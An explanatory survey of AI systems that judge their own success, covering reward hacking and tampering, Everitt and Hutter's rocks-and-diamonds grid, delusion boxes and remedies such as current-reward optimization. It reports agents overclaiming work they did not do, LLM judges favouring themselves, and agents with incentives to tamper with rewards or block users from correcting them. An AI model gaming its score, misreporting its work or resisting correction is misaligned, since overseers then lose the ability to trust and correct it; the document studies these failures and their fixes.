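# When the system that pursues a goal also decides what counts as the goal's target

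## Acting on a goal and judging it

An AI system that works toward a goal needs a way to tell which things the goal covers and whether it has dealt with them. Often the system decides both itself. AI models grade their own drafts, AI programs declare their own tasks finished, and some training methods use a model's rating of its own work as the score that shapes its later behavior. This creates a conflict of interest, because a favorable verdict benefits the system that gives it. Here, the *actor* is the part of a system that chooses actions or writes outputs in pursuit of a goal. The *judge* is whatever decides if something falls under the goal or satisfies it, whether a program, a test or a person.

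Suppose an AI program is told to review every relevant file in a folder of 100 files, 80 of which are relevant. It reads 40 of the relevant files and stops, so its correct score is 50%.

If the program also decides which files are relevant, it can rule that only the 40 it read were relevant and score 40 out of 40. If it instead decides what "reviewed" means, it can count a file as reviewed once it has seen the filename. Listing the folder displays every filename, so it scores 80 out of 80. In both cases the program scores 100% while 40 relevant files remain unread.

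The score is the number of files that pass as reviewed divided by the number that the goal covers. *Narrowing the scope* shrinks the denominator, and *loosening the standard of success* raises the numerator. When 40 of 80 relevant files have been read, reading one more raises the score from 50% to 51.25%. Counting an unread file as reviewed raises it by the same amount, for no work. Removing an unread file from the scope raises it less at first (40 out of 79 is about 50.6%), but the gain grows as the scope shrinks, and removing the last unread file adds 2.4 points. A program can also use both rulings. If it removes 20 unread files and passes the other 20 based on their names, it reports 60 out of 60, and neither ruling looks as bad as it would if applied to all 40 unread files.

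Using these levers is sometimes legitimate. Twenty of the 100 files really are irrelevant, so a reviewer can reasonably skip them. "Review" is also vague, and somebody has to decide whether it means reading every line, reading the first page or running a keyword search. The problem arises when whoever decides is also scored on the result.

### Models, agents and rewards

A model here is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, usually in ways it has learned from data. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage, and with further training it can answer questions, summarize documents and write code. Researchers call the big ones large language models, or LLMs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain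 outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, act on the web or hand parts of a job to other agents. The same document uses *specification* to mean a definition of the behavior that people want from a system, which can be as loose as "Review every relevant file."

The *target* of a goal is the set of things or outcomes in the world that the goal is about, here the 80 relevant files. The *scope* is the set of cases that the judge counts as covered. In a well-run review the two coincide. Checking this requires *ground truth*, a correct answor measured fact that does not depend on the judge's opinion. The folder has good ground truth about which files the agent opened, because a log records them. It has poor ground truth about which files are relevant, because somebody competent has to look at them to decide.

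In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set tasks in which every file needed review, which avoided the harder question of deciding which files did. They used a deliberately lenient standard that counted a file as touched once the agent had received a single line unique to it, though a filename alone was not enough. In one run on a folder of 100 files, the agent opened 41 and told the user that it had read the full source. Another agent truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them.

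Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries something and receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) separates two quantities that the word "reward" tends to run together. (Wireheading is an older name for reward tampering, which means gaining reward by influencing the process that produces it instead of doing the task.) The *intended reward* is the score an outcome deserves given the designer's purpose, and it depends on the true state of the world. The *implemented reward* is the score the system receives, and it depends only on the measured result. For the program that narrowed its scope, the intended reward is 50% and the implemented reward is 100%.

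Training responds only to the reward as implemented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and advises engineers to log measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

That drone does not control its own score, so a gap between the two rewards can arise without self-judging. Such a gap is normal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. The paper calls a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. It then shows that, across all possible policies (rules for choosing actions,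 which may include chance), two different rewards can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives the same score whatever happens. The theorem does not establish how often training will find the bad policies, but it does mean that a designer should expect some gap, and self-judging gives the actor a direct way to widen it.

For many tasks, such as writing a good summary, nobody can write the intended reward down as a formula. Developers instead collect ratings from people and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the implemented reward. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the human feedback behind such models is not always reliable. It also gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much disorder it detects. The robot might learn to turn off its sensors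 so that no disorder counts against it. Language models have done something similar in practice. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they frequently exploit flaws in their reward models during training, producing text that scores very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters.

A cheaper option is the *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used eleven models to judge free-form answers to questions about images, and gave each judge a human-written reference answer. On a sample of 400 conversations, the majority vote of the eleven agreed with human graders 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. These results depend heavily on the reference answer, because a judge without one also has to determine the right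 answer itself.

### Error, bias and conflict of interest

Judges make mistakes for different reasons, and a fix for one kind of mistake may not help with another. Suppose a judge makes random errors, marking five relevant files out of the 100 as irrelevant and five irrelevant ones as relevant, with no pattern. Over many reviews such errors roughly cancel, and asking the judge again exposes them. Smyth and colleagues asked the LLM judge that classified their agents' reports to assess each of 774 reports eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of them.

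That judge is therefore not very noisy, but its agreement with itself would not reveal a mistake that it makes every time. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and some of the reports came from other Claude models, so it may have judged those reports more leniently without the test showing it. It had less room to do so because it had a measured list of the files that each agent had and had not opened.

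Systematic bias is a lean in a consistent direction. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) for following complicated instructions, has an example. The language model GPT-OSS 120B was both one of three judges and one of the models tested. *ComplexIF* concludes that this judge squeezes all scores toward the middle and finds no clear sign that it prefers itself. GPT-OSS 120B gave itself a pass rate of 62.0%, 2.8 points above the other two judges' average, but it also gave 3.9 extra points to Qwen3.5 4B and 3.0 to Qwen3 32B, two weak models with no connection to it. It marked the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, 3.4 points below the other judges.

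A judge has a conflict of interest if the verdict changes the judge's own payoff, and the conflict exists before any verdict is given. English law objects to this arrangement on the old maxim that nobody may judge their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords disqualified a Lord Chancellor who had ruled in favor of a canal company while holding shares in it, though nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. GPT-OSS 120B also had a conflict of interest, and the evidence in *ComplexIF* suggests that it was biased, but that its bias had little to do with that conflict.

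It is hard to measure how much a judge favors its own work, because its scores also reflect its strictness and the work's real quality. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, separates these with a double subtraction. It takes the score a judge gives itself and subtracts the average score that judge gives the other models. It then calculates the same gap for the same model from the other judges' scores, and subtracts that from the first gap. The first subtraction removes the judge's strictness, which affects all its scores. The second removes the real quality of the judge's own work, which the other judges' scores also reflect. The remainder is the extra credit the judge gives itself.

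On the *ComplexIF* scores, though, this formula gives GPT-OSS 120B an excess of about 3.4 points. Subtracting averages corrects for a judge's general strictness but not for a tendency to compress scores toward the middle of the scale. A weak model that compresses scores will raise its own along with those of every other weak model. The same problem may affect the results of Sai Teja and colleagues, who adjusted for ability and leniency and still found that all eleven judges favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. Compression alone probably doesn't explain an excess in all eleven, but it may have inflated the 12.9.

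### How training can produce favorable verdicts without intent

In a benchmark, the judge's only payoff is a place in a ranking, and the score it gives has no effect on the model. That changes when developers feed the score back as reward.

Suppose they train the file-reviewing agent on the score that it reports for itself. The agent reads 40 relevant files every time, but its reports vary between attempts, as a language model's outputs do. In 19 attempts out of 20, it accurately reports 50%. In the other, it happens to treat the unread files as irrelevant and reports 100%. A common training method, which Africa and Ting also used, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards, here about 52.5%. The 100% report is 47.5 points above the average, so the algorithm makes reports like it more likely. The accurate reports are 2.5 points below, so the algorithm makes them a little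 less likely. Reports of 100% are then more common in the next round, and the process repeats.

That loop can work even if the agent doesn't want a high score, understand the training or know that its report is false. But the agent must produce a narrowed report at least once, because the algorithm cannot reinforce something the agent never does. If an outside judge with the correct list of 80 files assigns the score instead, the effect disappears. Every attempt then scores 50% however the report is worded, and the agent can raise its reward only by reading more files.

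Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar lies behind the behavior of real agents, though they did not test it. On an easy task, doing the work and reporting it done go together. As tasks get longer and more tedious, the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it takes as little as before. Developers also often give a single reward for a whole run, so a false line in the closing summary can be rewarded along with everything that went well earlier. Overclaims can still be measured without a theory of the agent's intent. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, which anyone with the record can check.

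### Asimov's robots

Isaac Asimov's 1974 science fiction story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" describes robots that judge the scope of their own duties. Asimov's robots follow three built-in laws. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. The manufacturer, U.S. Robots, wants to bring robots to Earth, where the laws as written would oblige them to obey anyone they meet, including irresponsible people. Its director of research therefore designs a new series, called George, to start by obeying every order and gradually learn whose orders deserve obedience.

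George Ten asks to think the problem through with George Nine, the robot built just before it. They first advise the company to get the public used to robots by making simple mechanical birds and insects. The company then switches them off and stores them, but they keep talking in the brief spells when their power rises high enough for speech. They agree that an educated, principled and rational person has a better claim to obedience than an ignorant and immoral one, and that physical differences such as skin color or disability should not count. By those criteria, they conclude that they are themselves the best-qualified humans they know of. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a study of the stories as an exercise in design, quotes one George judging the other to be a human "more fit than the others".

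Each step is defensible, and the company had asked for roughly this kind of discrimination. But the duty to obey depends on the word "human", and the robots decide what that word means. They widened its scope to include themselves and then ranked its members so that their own orders came first, without needing to narrow the scope as the file-reviewing program did. Clarke also discusses Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), in which the people who design the robots can build in whatever definition of "human" suits them. Anyone outside that definition is in just as much danger, but the designers, rather than the robots, have the conflict of interest.

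## Why an agent can gain by changing its own measure of success

Asimov's robots put their own orders first by reinterpreting one word in their instructions. An AI agent may have a more direct route, because the program that computes its reward runs on a computer. If the agent's actions can reach that computer, it may be able to change the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) worked out when an agent gains by doing so, and how designers could change its objective so that it no longer gains. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna coauthored the 2021 revision with them.

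Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its score, from *reward gaming*, in which it exploits a mistake in the scoring rule without changing the rule. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent that used the bug to overwrite its score would be tampering, while one that found an endless supply of coins would be gaming the reward. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and Hutter's paper, a program that administers a computer system notices that one variable in memory matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

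The implemented reward at time t is R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and θₜ is the scoring rule's settings. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; θ∗), where θ∗ is the settings that match the designer's purpose. For the agent that reviews files, S includes which files it has read, and θ includes the definitions of "relevant" and "reviewed". Doing the job raises both rewards by changing S, while tampering with the settings raises only the implemented reward, by changing θ. The agent can also leave θ alone and falsify the information about S that reaches the scoring rule, a problem that calls for different remedies.

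### A grid of rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid on which an agent walks around and pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, and no rocks. At every time step the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The settings d and r start at +1 and −1, which match the user's wishes. But each setting has a tile on the grid, and the setting switches between +1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on that tile.

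Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the agent leaves the settings alone, it does best by delivering only the diamond, for an implemented and intended reward of 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock tile, r becomes +1, and delivering all three objects triples the implemented reward to 1 + 2 = 3 per step. But each rock still counts as −1 in the intended reward, which falls to 1 − 2 = −1 per step and leaves the user worse off than if the agent had stood still.

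| d | r | Best contents of the goal area | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | the diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Tampering takes time, so an agent gains from it only if the task is long enough. Suppose an honest agent delivers the diamond by step 10 and then collects a reward of 1 per step. A tampering agent needs until step 30 to flip the tile and push everything into place, and it collects nothing before then but 3 per step afterward. Their totals are equal at step 40. In a 35-step test the honest agent collects 25 and the tampering agent 15, but over 100 steps the honest agent collects 90 and the tampering agent 210. Good behavior in short tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well on long tasks.

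### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding such opportunities without numerical calculations. A causal influence diagram consists of points connected by arrows. The points stand for the agent's decisions, the rewards whose total it maximizes, and other features of the situation. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y.

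In one of their examples, an app recommends a daily calorie intake, and its reward is the user's fitness. The app can observe only the step count on the user's fitness tracker. Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness. Knowing the user's physical activity would improve the app's recommendations, so the app has an incentive to learn it. But no arrow leads from the recommendation to physical activity, so in this diagram the app cannot gain by trying to make the user exercise more. If eating less makes people move less, the designer has left out an arrow, and the conclusion no longer holds.

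An agent can gain by controlling X only if it can affect X and X affects its reward. On the diagram, this appears as a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent can't gain by controlling X, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A chain means that the agent would gain under some probabilities and rewards, but not necessarily the actual ones. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a scoring rule that already gives every state full marks.

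In the grid, the agent's first action, A₁, can reach the next reward, R₂, in two ways:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the agent moves a diamond, and the new state of the world earns more.
- A₁ → θ₂ → R₂: the agent flips a setting, and the same state of the world earns more.

The user benefits only from the chain through the world. Everitt and Hutter look for changes to the agent's objective that cut the chain through the settings but leave the one through the world intact. Africa and Ting later stated a related lemma for models whose own grades serve as their reward.

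Researchers have since used the same diagrams for other purposes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that uses them to define honesty, deception and manipulation by AI systems, and to design a recommendation system that does not polarize its users' politics. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method and uses the chain criterion to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states and rewards, though an ordinary agent does.

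An agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward without being able to. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post about the analysis, judged that agents of the time could not do it in most environments. That was less true by 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cited evidence that leading models could already tamper with their rewards in weak ways, in scenarios that researchers set up for the purpose. The paper adds that the problem is hard to avoid because a real computer that stores reward values is part of the agent's environment, whereas the theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside it.

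### Scoring the future by the present rule

Everitt and Hutter expect that locking away or encrypting the scoring program will eventually fail, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. They therefore look for objectives under which the agent would gain nothing by breaking in.

Everitt and Hutter's simplest remedy changes one subscript in the agent's objective. At time t, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected total of R(Sₖ; θₖ) over future times k, so it scores each future state by the settings that will be in force then. A *current-reward* agent instead maximizes the expected total of R(Sₖ; θₜ), so it scores every future state by the settings in force now, which its next action comes too late to change. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code,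 including its objective.

In the grid, the current-reward agent compares the two plans using d = +1 and r = −1 throughout. Delivering the diamond scores 1 per step. Flipping the rock tile and delivering everything scores −1, because the agent ignores the new value of r. The agent therefore delivers the diamond.

To make this comparison, the agent must be able to find out what reward the present rule would give to a state it has only imagined. Everitt and Hutter call this *query access*. In the grid, it means giving the agent the formula and telling it which tiles hold the settings. In many applications, the reward function is a computer program that the agent could call, but the agent must describe the imagined state in a form the program can read.

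Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in a version of the grid where rocks outnumbered diamonds and the agent could push around the words that defined the reward. A standard agent soon learned to change the words and collect rocks. It earned more reward than the current-reward agent, which left the words alone, but the current-reward agent did much better at collecting the diamonds the user wanted. The test covered only one small world, where the designers could identify the exact objects that made up the reward function.

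#### Planning around later changes

The settings may still change by accident, or the user may change them. A current-reward agent will then act on the new settings, so it may not follow the plan it made earlier. Economists call this time inconsistency, and Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that take it into account when planning from agents that ignore it.

Suppose the shortest path to the diamond crosses the rock tile, and a detour takes two more steps. An agent that ignores time inconsistency assumes that all its later actions will serve its current settings. It therefore sees no downside to crossing the tile and takes the short path. Crossing sets r to +1, and from the next step on the agent evaluates its plans by the new setting and fetches the rocks. It ends up with an implemented reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1, like the tampering agent, although it never had an incentive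 to tamper.

An agent that considers time inconsistency foresees this. Judged by its present settings, crossing the tile eventually leads to −1 per step instead of 1, so the agent gains by taking the detour and keeping its settings, despite the small delay. The diagram shows this influence as the path A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃, followed by a reward that still uses the present settings, θ₁. Today's action affects tomorrow's settings, which affect tomorrow's action and therefore the state of the world.

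That protects the user from accidents, but if the user decides to collect rocks after all and walks over to change r, the agent also gains by blocking the way. An agent that ignores time inconsistency has no incentive to prevent the user from correcting its objective. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent *weakly corrigible*.

An agent that ignores future changes to its settings may still do irreversible damage. Everitt and Hutter imagine such an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later withdraw the reward for more, but it starts the process anyway because its current settings reward every diamond.

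Designers may also get one of these behaviors without choosing it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates actions by what the agent goes on to do, may naturally lead to agents that consider time inconsistency. Q-learning, which assumes that the best available action will follow, may naturally lead to agents that ignore it.

#### A test with learned rewards

The grid's designers gave the agent its reward formula. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests the current-reward idea on agents that have to learn what earns reward. The agent first trains on data that contains no hacking and learns to estimate how much reward a course of action will bring. Afterward, whenever an experience brings a reward that differs from the agent's estimate, the method trains two copies of the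 agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies' behavior by the agent's current estimate and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

One of the seven tasks is a variant of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the implemented reward for rocks from −1 to +10. In all seven tasks, ordinary agents learned to hack the reward, while the method earned about as much intended reward as an agent trained on that reward directly. The extra training made the three robot-control tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

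Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler agent that did not compare the two copies. It accepted every experience and kept its first learned reward model unchanged. In five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, it matched the agent trained on the intended reward. So most of the protection in those tasks came from a reward model that had learned from clean data and could not change afterward, rather than from the comparison. The comparison helped most clearly in a task where a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, and the simpler agent did far worse there than the full method.

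The clean data matters just as much to the full method. In the task where Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of practice, 300 steps were enough for every run to avoid hacking, but with no practice the method did no better than an ordinary agent. They also prove that if the agent's estimate is always within ε of the intended total, the method rejects any experience that would lower the intended total by more than 2ε. But a designer couldn't know ε without already knowing the intended reward.

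### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

When nobody can write down the reward, people give feedback as the agent works, and the settings of the reward rule change in response. This lets people correct a bad rule, but the agent may then gain by influencing their feedback.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent can gather rocks, gather diamonds, or ask either an expert or a fool what the user likes. The user likes diamonds, and the expert has already told the agent so. An attempt to gather a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and an attempt to gather a rock always succeeds. Each success earns a reward of 1 if the object matches the latest feedback. With two actions left, trying for diamonds twice earns 0.5 on average. Asking the fool, who always answers "rock", and then gathering a rock earns 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool, even though its intended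 reward is then 0 because the user likes diamonds.

Current-reward optimization prevents this if the agent ignores time inconsistency. The agent then scores both plans by the expert's answer, which gives 0.5 for diamonds and 0 for the rock. Two other remedies give the same result here. They make the agent learn from feedback but prevent it from gaining by steering that learning.

Under *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended settings θ∗ as an unknown fact about the world, and feedback only as evidence about it. It values a plan by averaging R(Sₖ; θ∗) over the possible values of θ∗, weighting each value by its probability given everything the agent would have seen by the end of the plan. The agent's model includes the fact that the fool says "rock" whatever the user likes, so the answer is not evidence about θ∗, and gathering a rock is worth 0.

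Under *counterfactual learning*, the designer chooses a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that does not disturb the feedback. The agent predicts what settings people would have arrived at if it had followed that policy. It then uses those settings to score the actual results of its plans. If the safe policy never consults the fool, the settings still favor diamonds, so the rock again earns 0.

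Both kinds of learner also deliver the diamond in the original grid. A direct learner doesn't treat r = +1 as evidence that the user likes rocks if it flipped the tile itself. A counterfactual learner whose safe policy is to stand still uses the value r would have had under that policy, which is −1, so it still counts rocks against a plan.

These learners can improve on a current-reward agent when the user has more to tell them. Further feedback gives a direct learner better information about θ∗, which leads to better plans, so the learner has a reason to keep the user able to give that feedback. If the learner can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds, it also has a reason not to start a process that will make more.

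All of this depends on the direct learner's model of where feedback comes from. An undecided agent that mistook the fool for an expert would hear "rock", believe it, and gather rocks for a user who likes diamonds. An agent might also exploit a flawed model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes agents that delude themselves to satisfy a given objective from agents that shift the evidence toward objectives that are easier to satisfy. A standard agent that asks the fool is doing something close to shifting the evidence, and direct learning rules this out only if the model labels the fool correctly.

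Counterfactual learning needs a safe policy that still lets people give useful feedback. Standing still is safe in the grid, but it may teach an agent very little about a complicated job. The agent must also predict feedback that nobody gave. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these rewards are harder to specify than current-reward optimization and take more computation. They suggest a combination in which the agent learns by one of these methods but ignores possible changes to the method itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the method with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. Decoupled approval, a simpler training method, prevents an action from affecting the feedback that evaluates it.

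### Fooling an unchanged rule

These remedies don't help if a sound scoring rule receives false information. Everitt and Hutter show this with another version of the grid, in which the agent's view covers only the four tiles to its upper right. The scoring rule uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Once fake diamonds cover all four visible tiles, the agent walks to the goal area and gets the highest available reward, even though it hasn't moved the real diamond.

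The formula has not changed, so scoring the future by today's formula makes no difference. On the diagram, the action now affects how the camera image relates to the world, which affects the image and then the reward. Everitt and Hutter call this *tampering with the reward function's input*. The file-reviewing agent did something similar when it listed filenames and counted the files as reviewed, but the fake diamonds also corrupt what the agent sees.

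Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined idealized agents that can compute the best plan exactly, and gave them a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite everything it observes. If an agent receives its reward as part of its observations, it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

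The agent cannot be certain that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau ask how high the probability p of its existence must be before the agent uses it. Let m be the average reward the agent expects without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least p, even if the agent gets nothing when the box doesn't exist. Not using it is worth at most p × m + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − m), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% if m is 0.5 and about 91% if m is 0.9. A higher m can delay the switch, but the agent can become more certain that the box exists as it explores.

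Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, to give itself observations that meet the goal. So would an agent rewarded for predicting its observations, because it could feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, since it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not as full proofs.

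They then allow the environment to overwrite the agent's program. Once the agent has fixed its observed reward at 1, only losing its program can lower that reward. They argue that in a simplified case, the agent's best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent designed only to survive. A user who tries to repair the agent then threatens its reward.

When the agent uses the box to cover its camera lens with pictures, it has a harder time finding its way, so an agent that needs to see may gain more by leaving the camera alone. But as Everitt and Hutter point out, this holds only if the agent and the scoring rule use the same camera. If the rule has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

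### Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs

One answer is to base the score on the agent's whole history, including its actions, instead of only the latest image. In the grid with the fake diamonds, a rule could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and stops, which delivers the diamond. Such a rule exists whenever some fixed sequence of responses reliably achieves the goal. But anyone who could write that rule could program those steps directly. A useful rule would have to reward success however the agent achieved it.

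In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes scoring the agent by its own model of the world. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is pleased because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs would change what he sees but not what he believes about his own dogs. Such an agent would learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations. The designer's specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", would then have to match something in that model.

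Hibbard gives an example of how this can make delusion unattractive. The agent observes a true-or-false value and has to predict it at the next time step. The value stays the same for four time steps and then changes at random, so the agent can predict it correctly three times out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently replaced its observations with a signal of its own, it could no longer follow the value and would score 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

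That example favors the proposal because the agent's job is to guess correctly, so accurate information helps it earn reward. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would place no value on further observation. He also says he has shown the result only by examples, not for a broad class of agents. For a job such as delivering diamonds, the argument is that the agent uses its model to predict the effect of each plan. An accurate model would predict that taping pictures to the lens leaves the real diamond where it is, so that plan would earn nothing.

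In Everitt and Hutter's version of the grid, the agent has a reason to keep track of the real diamond even after it has covered its lens. A fifth fake picture removes all the others and restores the view, so a model trained to predict future images predicts more accurately if it tracks what lies behind the pictures. With such a model, the agent believes that the goal area is empty and gets no reward, so it does better by delivering the diamond for a reward of 1.

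This protection can disappear without an accurate model. In one task used by Opryshko and colleagues, an agent waters tomatoes and has access to a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Their method kept the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes even when the bucket was used. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. But the researchers supplied the model by hand, which solved the hardest part of the problem in advance.

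Hibbard answers this kind of objection in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. That is a fair reply for random errors, but an agent that searches for high-scoring plans tends to find the errors that raise its score. In one run on a simulated robot, Opryshko and colleagues saw their simpler agent exploit mistakes in its frozen reward model. The reward it predicted rose far above what was achievable, while its actual performance collapsed.

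### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Everitt and Hutter's results hold only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. They assume that the agent's reward function and its model of the world are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if other people or programs can read them. Suppose that a trading partner will sign a contract only with an agent whose settings reward keeping promises. Changing those settings then changes the partner's behavior and, through it, the state of the world, so the agent can gain by tampering even if it scores that state by its old settings.

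The analysis also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings, with known channels for actions and observations. A program that can copy itself, edit its memory or start other programs may have no such boundary. The results concern agents that maximize the objective in the diagram, whereas training only makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A trained model may also learn habits that nobody included in its objective.

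Belief-based rewards also depend on how the agent's model of the world represents its beliefs, which can change as the agent learns. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a diamond has been delivered and represents this as (0.9, 0.1), with the probability of success first. A later version may reverse the order and represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule that still uses the first number will then give the highest reward when the agent is surest that it has failed. An agent that plans around such changes may gain by preventing updates to its model, even those that would make the model more accurate. An agent that ignores future changes to its model doesn't have this incentive, but the designer still has to update the scoring rule along with the model.

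### Bad rules and misread beliefs

An agent with no incentive to tamper can still follow a bad rule. Suppose the designer of the original grid forgets that rocks are unwelcome and sets r to +1 from the start. A current-reward agent then delivers the diamond and both rocks without needing to touch a tile. It receives 3 per step and leaves the user with −1, as the tampering agent did. DeepMind (2020), the AI company where Everitt worked, attributes this kind of failure to a wrong specification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If their method's reward model had learned that boosts are valuable, it would score that behavior highly.

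Direct learning goes further by treating the rule as something to discover. But it needs a correct account of how people's feedback relates to what they want, and somebody has to specify that too.

With belief-based rewards, the designer also has to know what the agent's beliefs mean. The scoring rule may receive a long list of numbers from inside a neural network, which it has to use to determine whether the agent believes that there is a diamond in the goal area. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may be able to score highly by entering belief states that the rule misinterprets. The agent would only have to find a situation that it represents in much the same way as a delivered diamond, without tampering with its camera, its model or its settings.

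## Goals defined in terms of the agent's own concepts

The designers of the grid decided which objects were diamonds, so the agent didn't have to. Outside a grid, an agent has to tell diamonds from other stones, harm from inconvenience, or humans from everything else, using concepts it has learned. Those concepts determine what counts toward its goal, so the agent can count the wrong things even if it has no scoring program to break into and no camera to cover.

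*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) summarizes a 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues that includes two mistakes of this kind. In a *scope* error, the implemented reward measures the right properties but only in some of the cases. A robot guard might identify people correctly but count only those on the ground floor. In an *ontological* error, the implemented reward uses different properties from the intended ones to represent the concept. For example, a guard that identifies people by body heat might overlook anyone in an insulated suit. The designer can fix the scope error by adding the missing floors. The ontological error is harder to fix because the robot and its designer use different properties to identify people, and the designer may not know how they differ.

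### Valuing things that nobody observes

People care about many things that they never observe directly. A parent who wants a child to be happy infers the child's happiness from evidence such as a smile, a tone of voice or a school report. Happiness is an unobserved variable in the parent's model of the world. The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to say what it would mean for an AI to learn a person's values. The *pointers problem*, as he calls it, is to determine what the variables in the person's model point to in the world, or in the AI's model of the world.

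Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action with the highest expected value of u(X). X is all the variables in the person's model, most of them unobserved, and u gives a value to each way they could turn out. An AI meant to help the person should try to raise u(X), but X belongs to the person's model, and the AI has its own. If the person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to that variable. The AI could adopt the person's model, but then it would predict the world badly. If it keeps its own model, it may have nothing to put into u.

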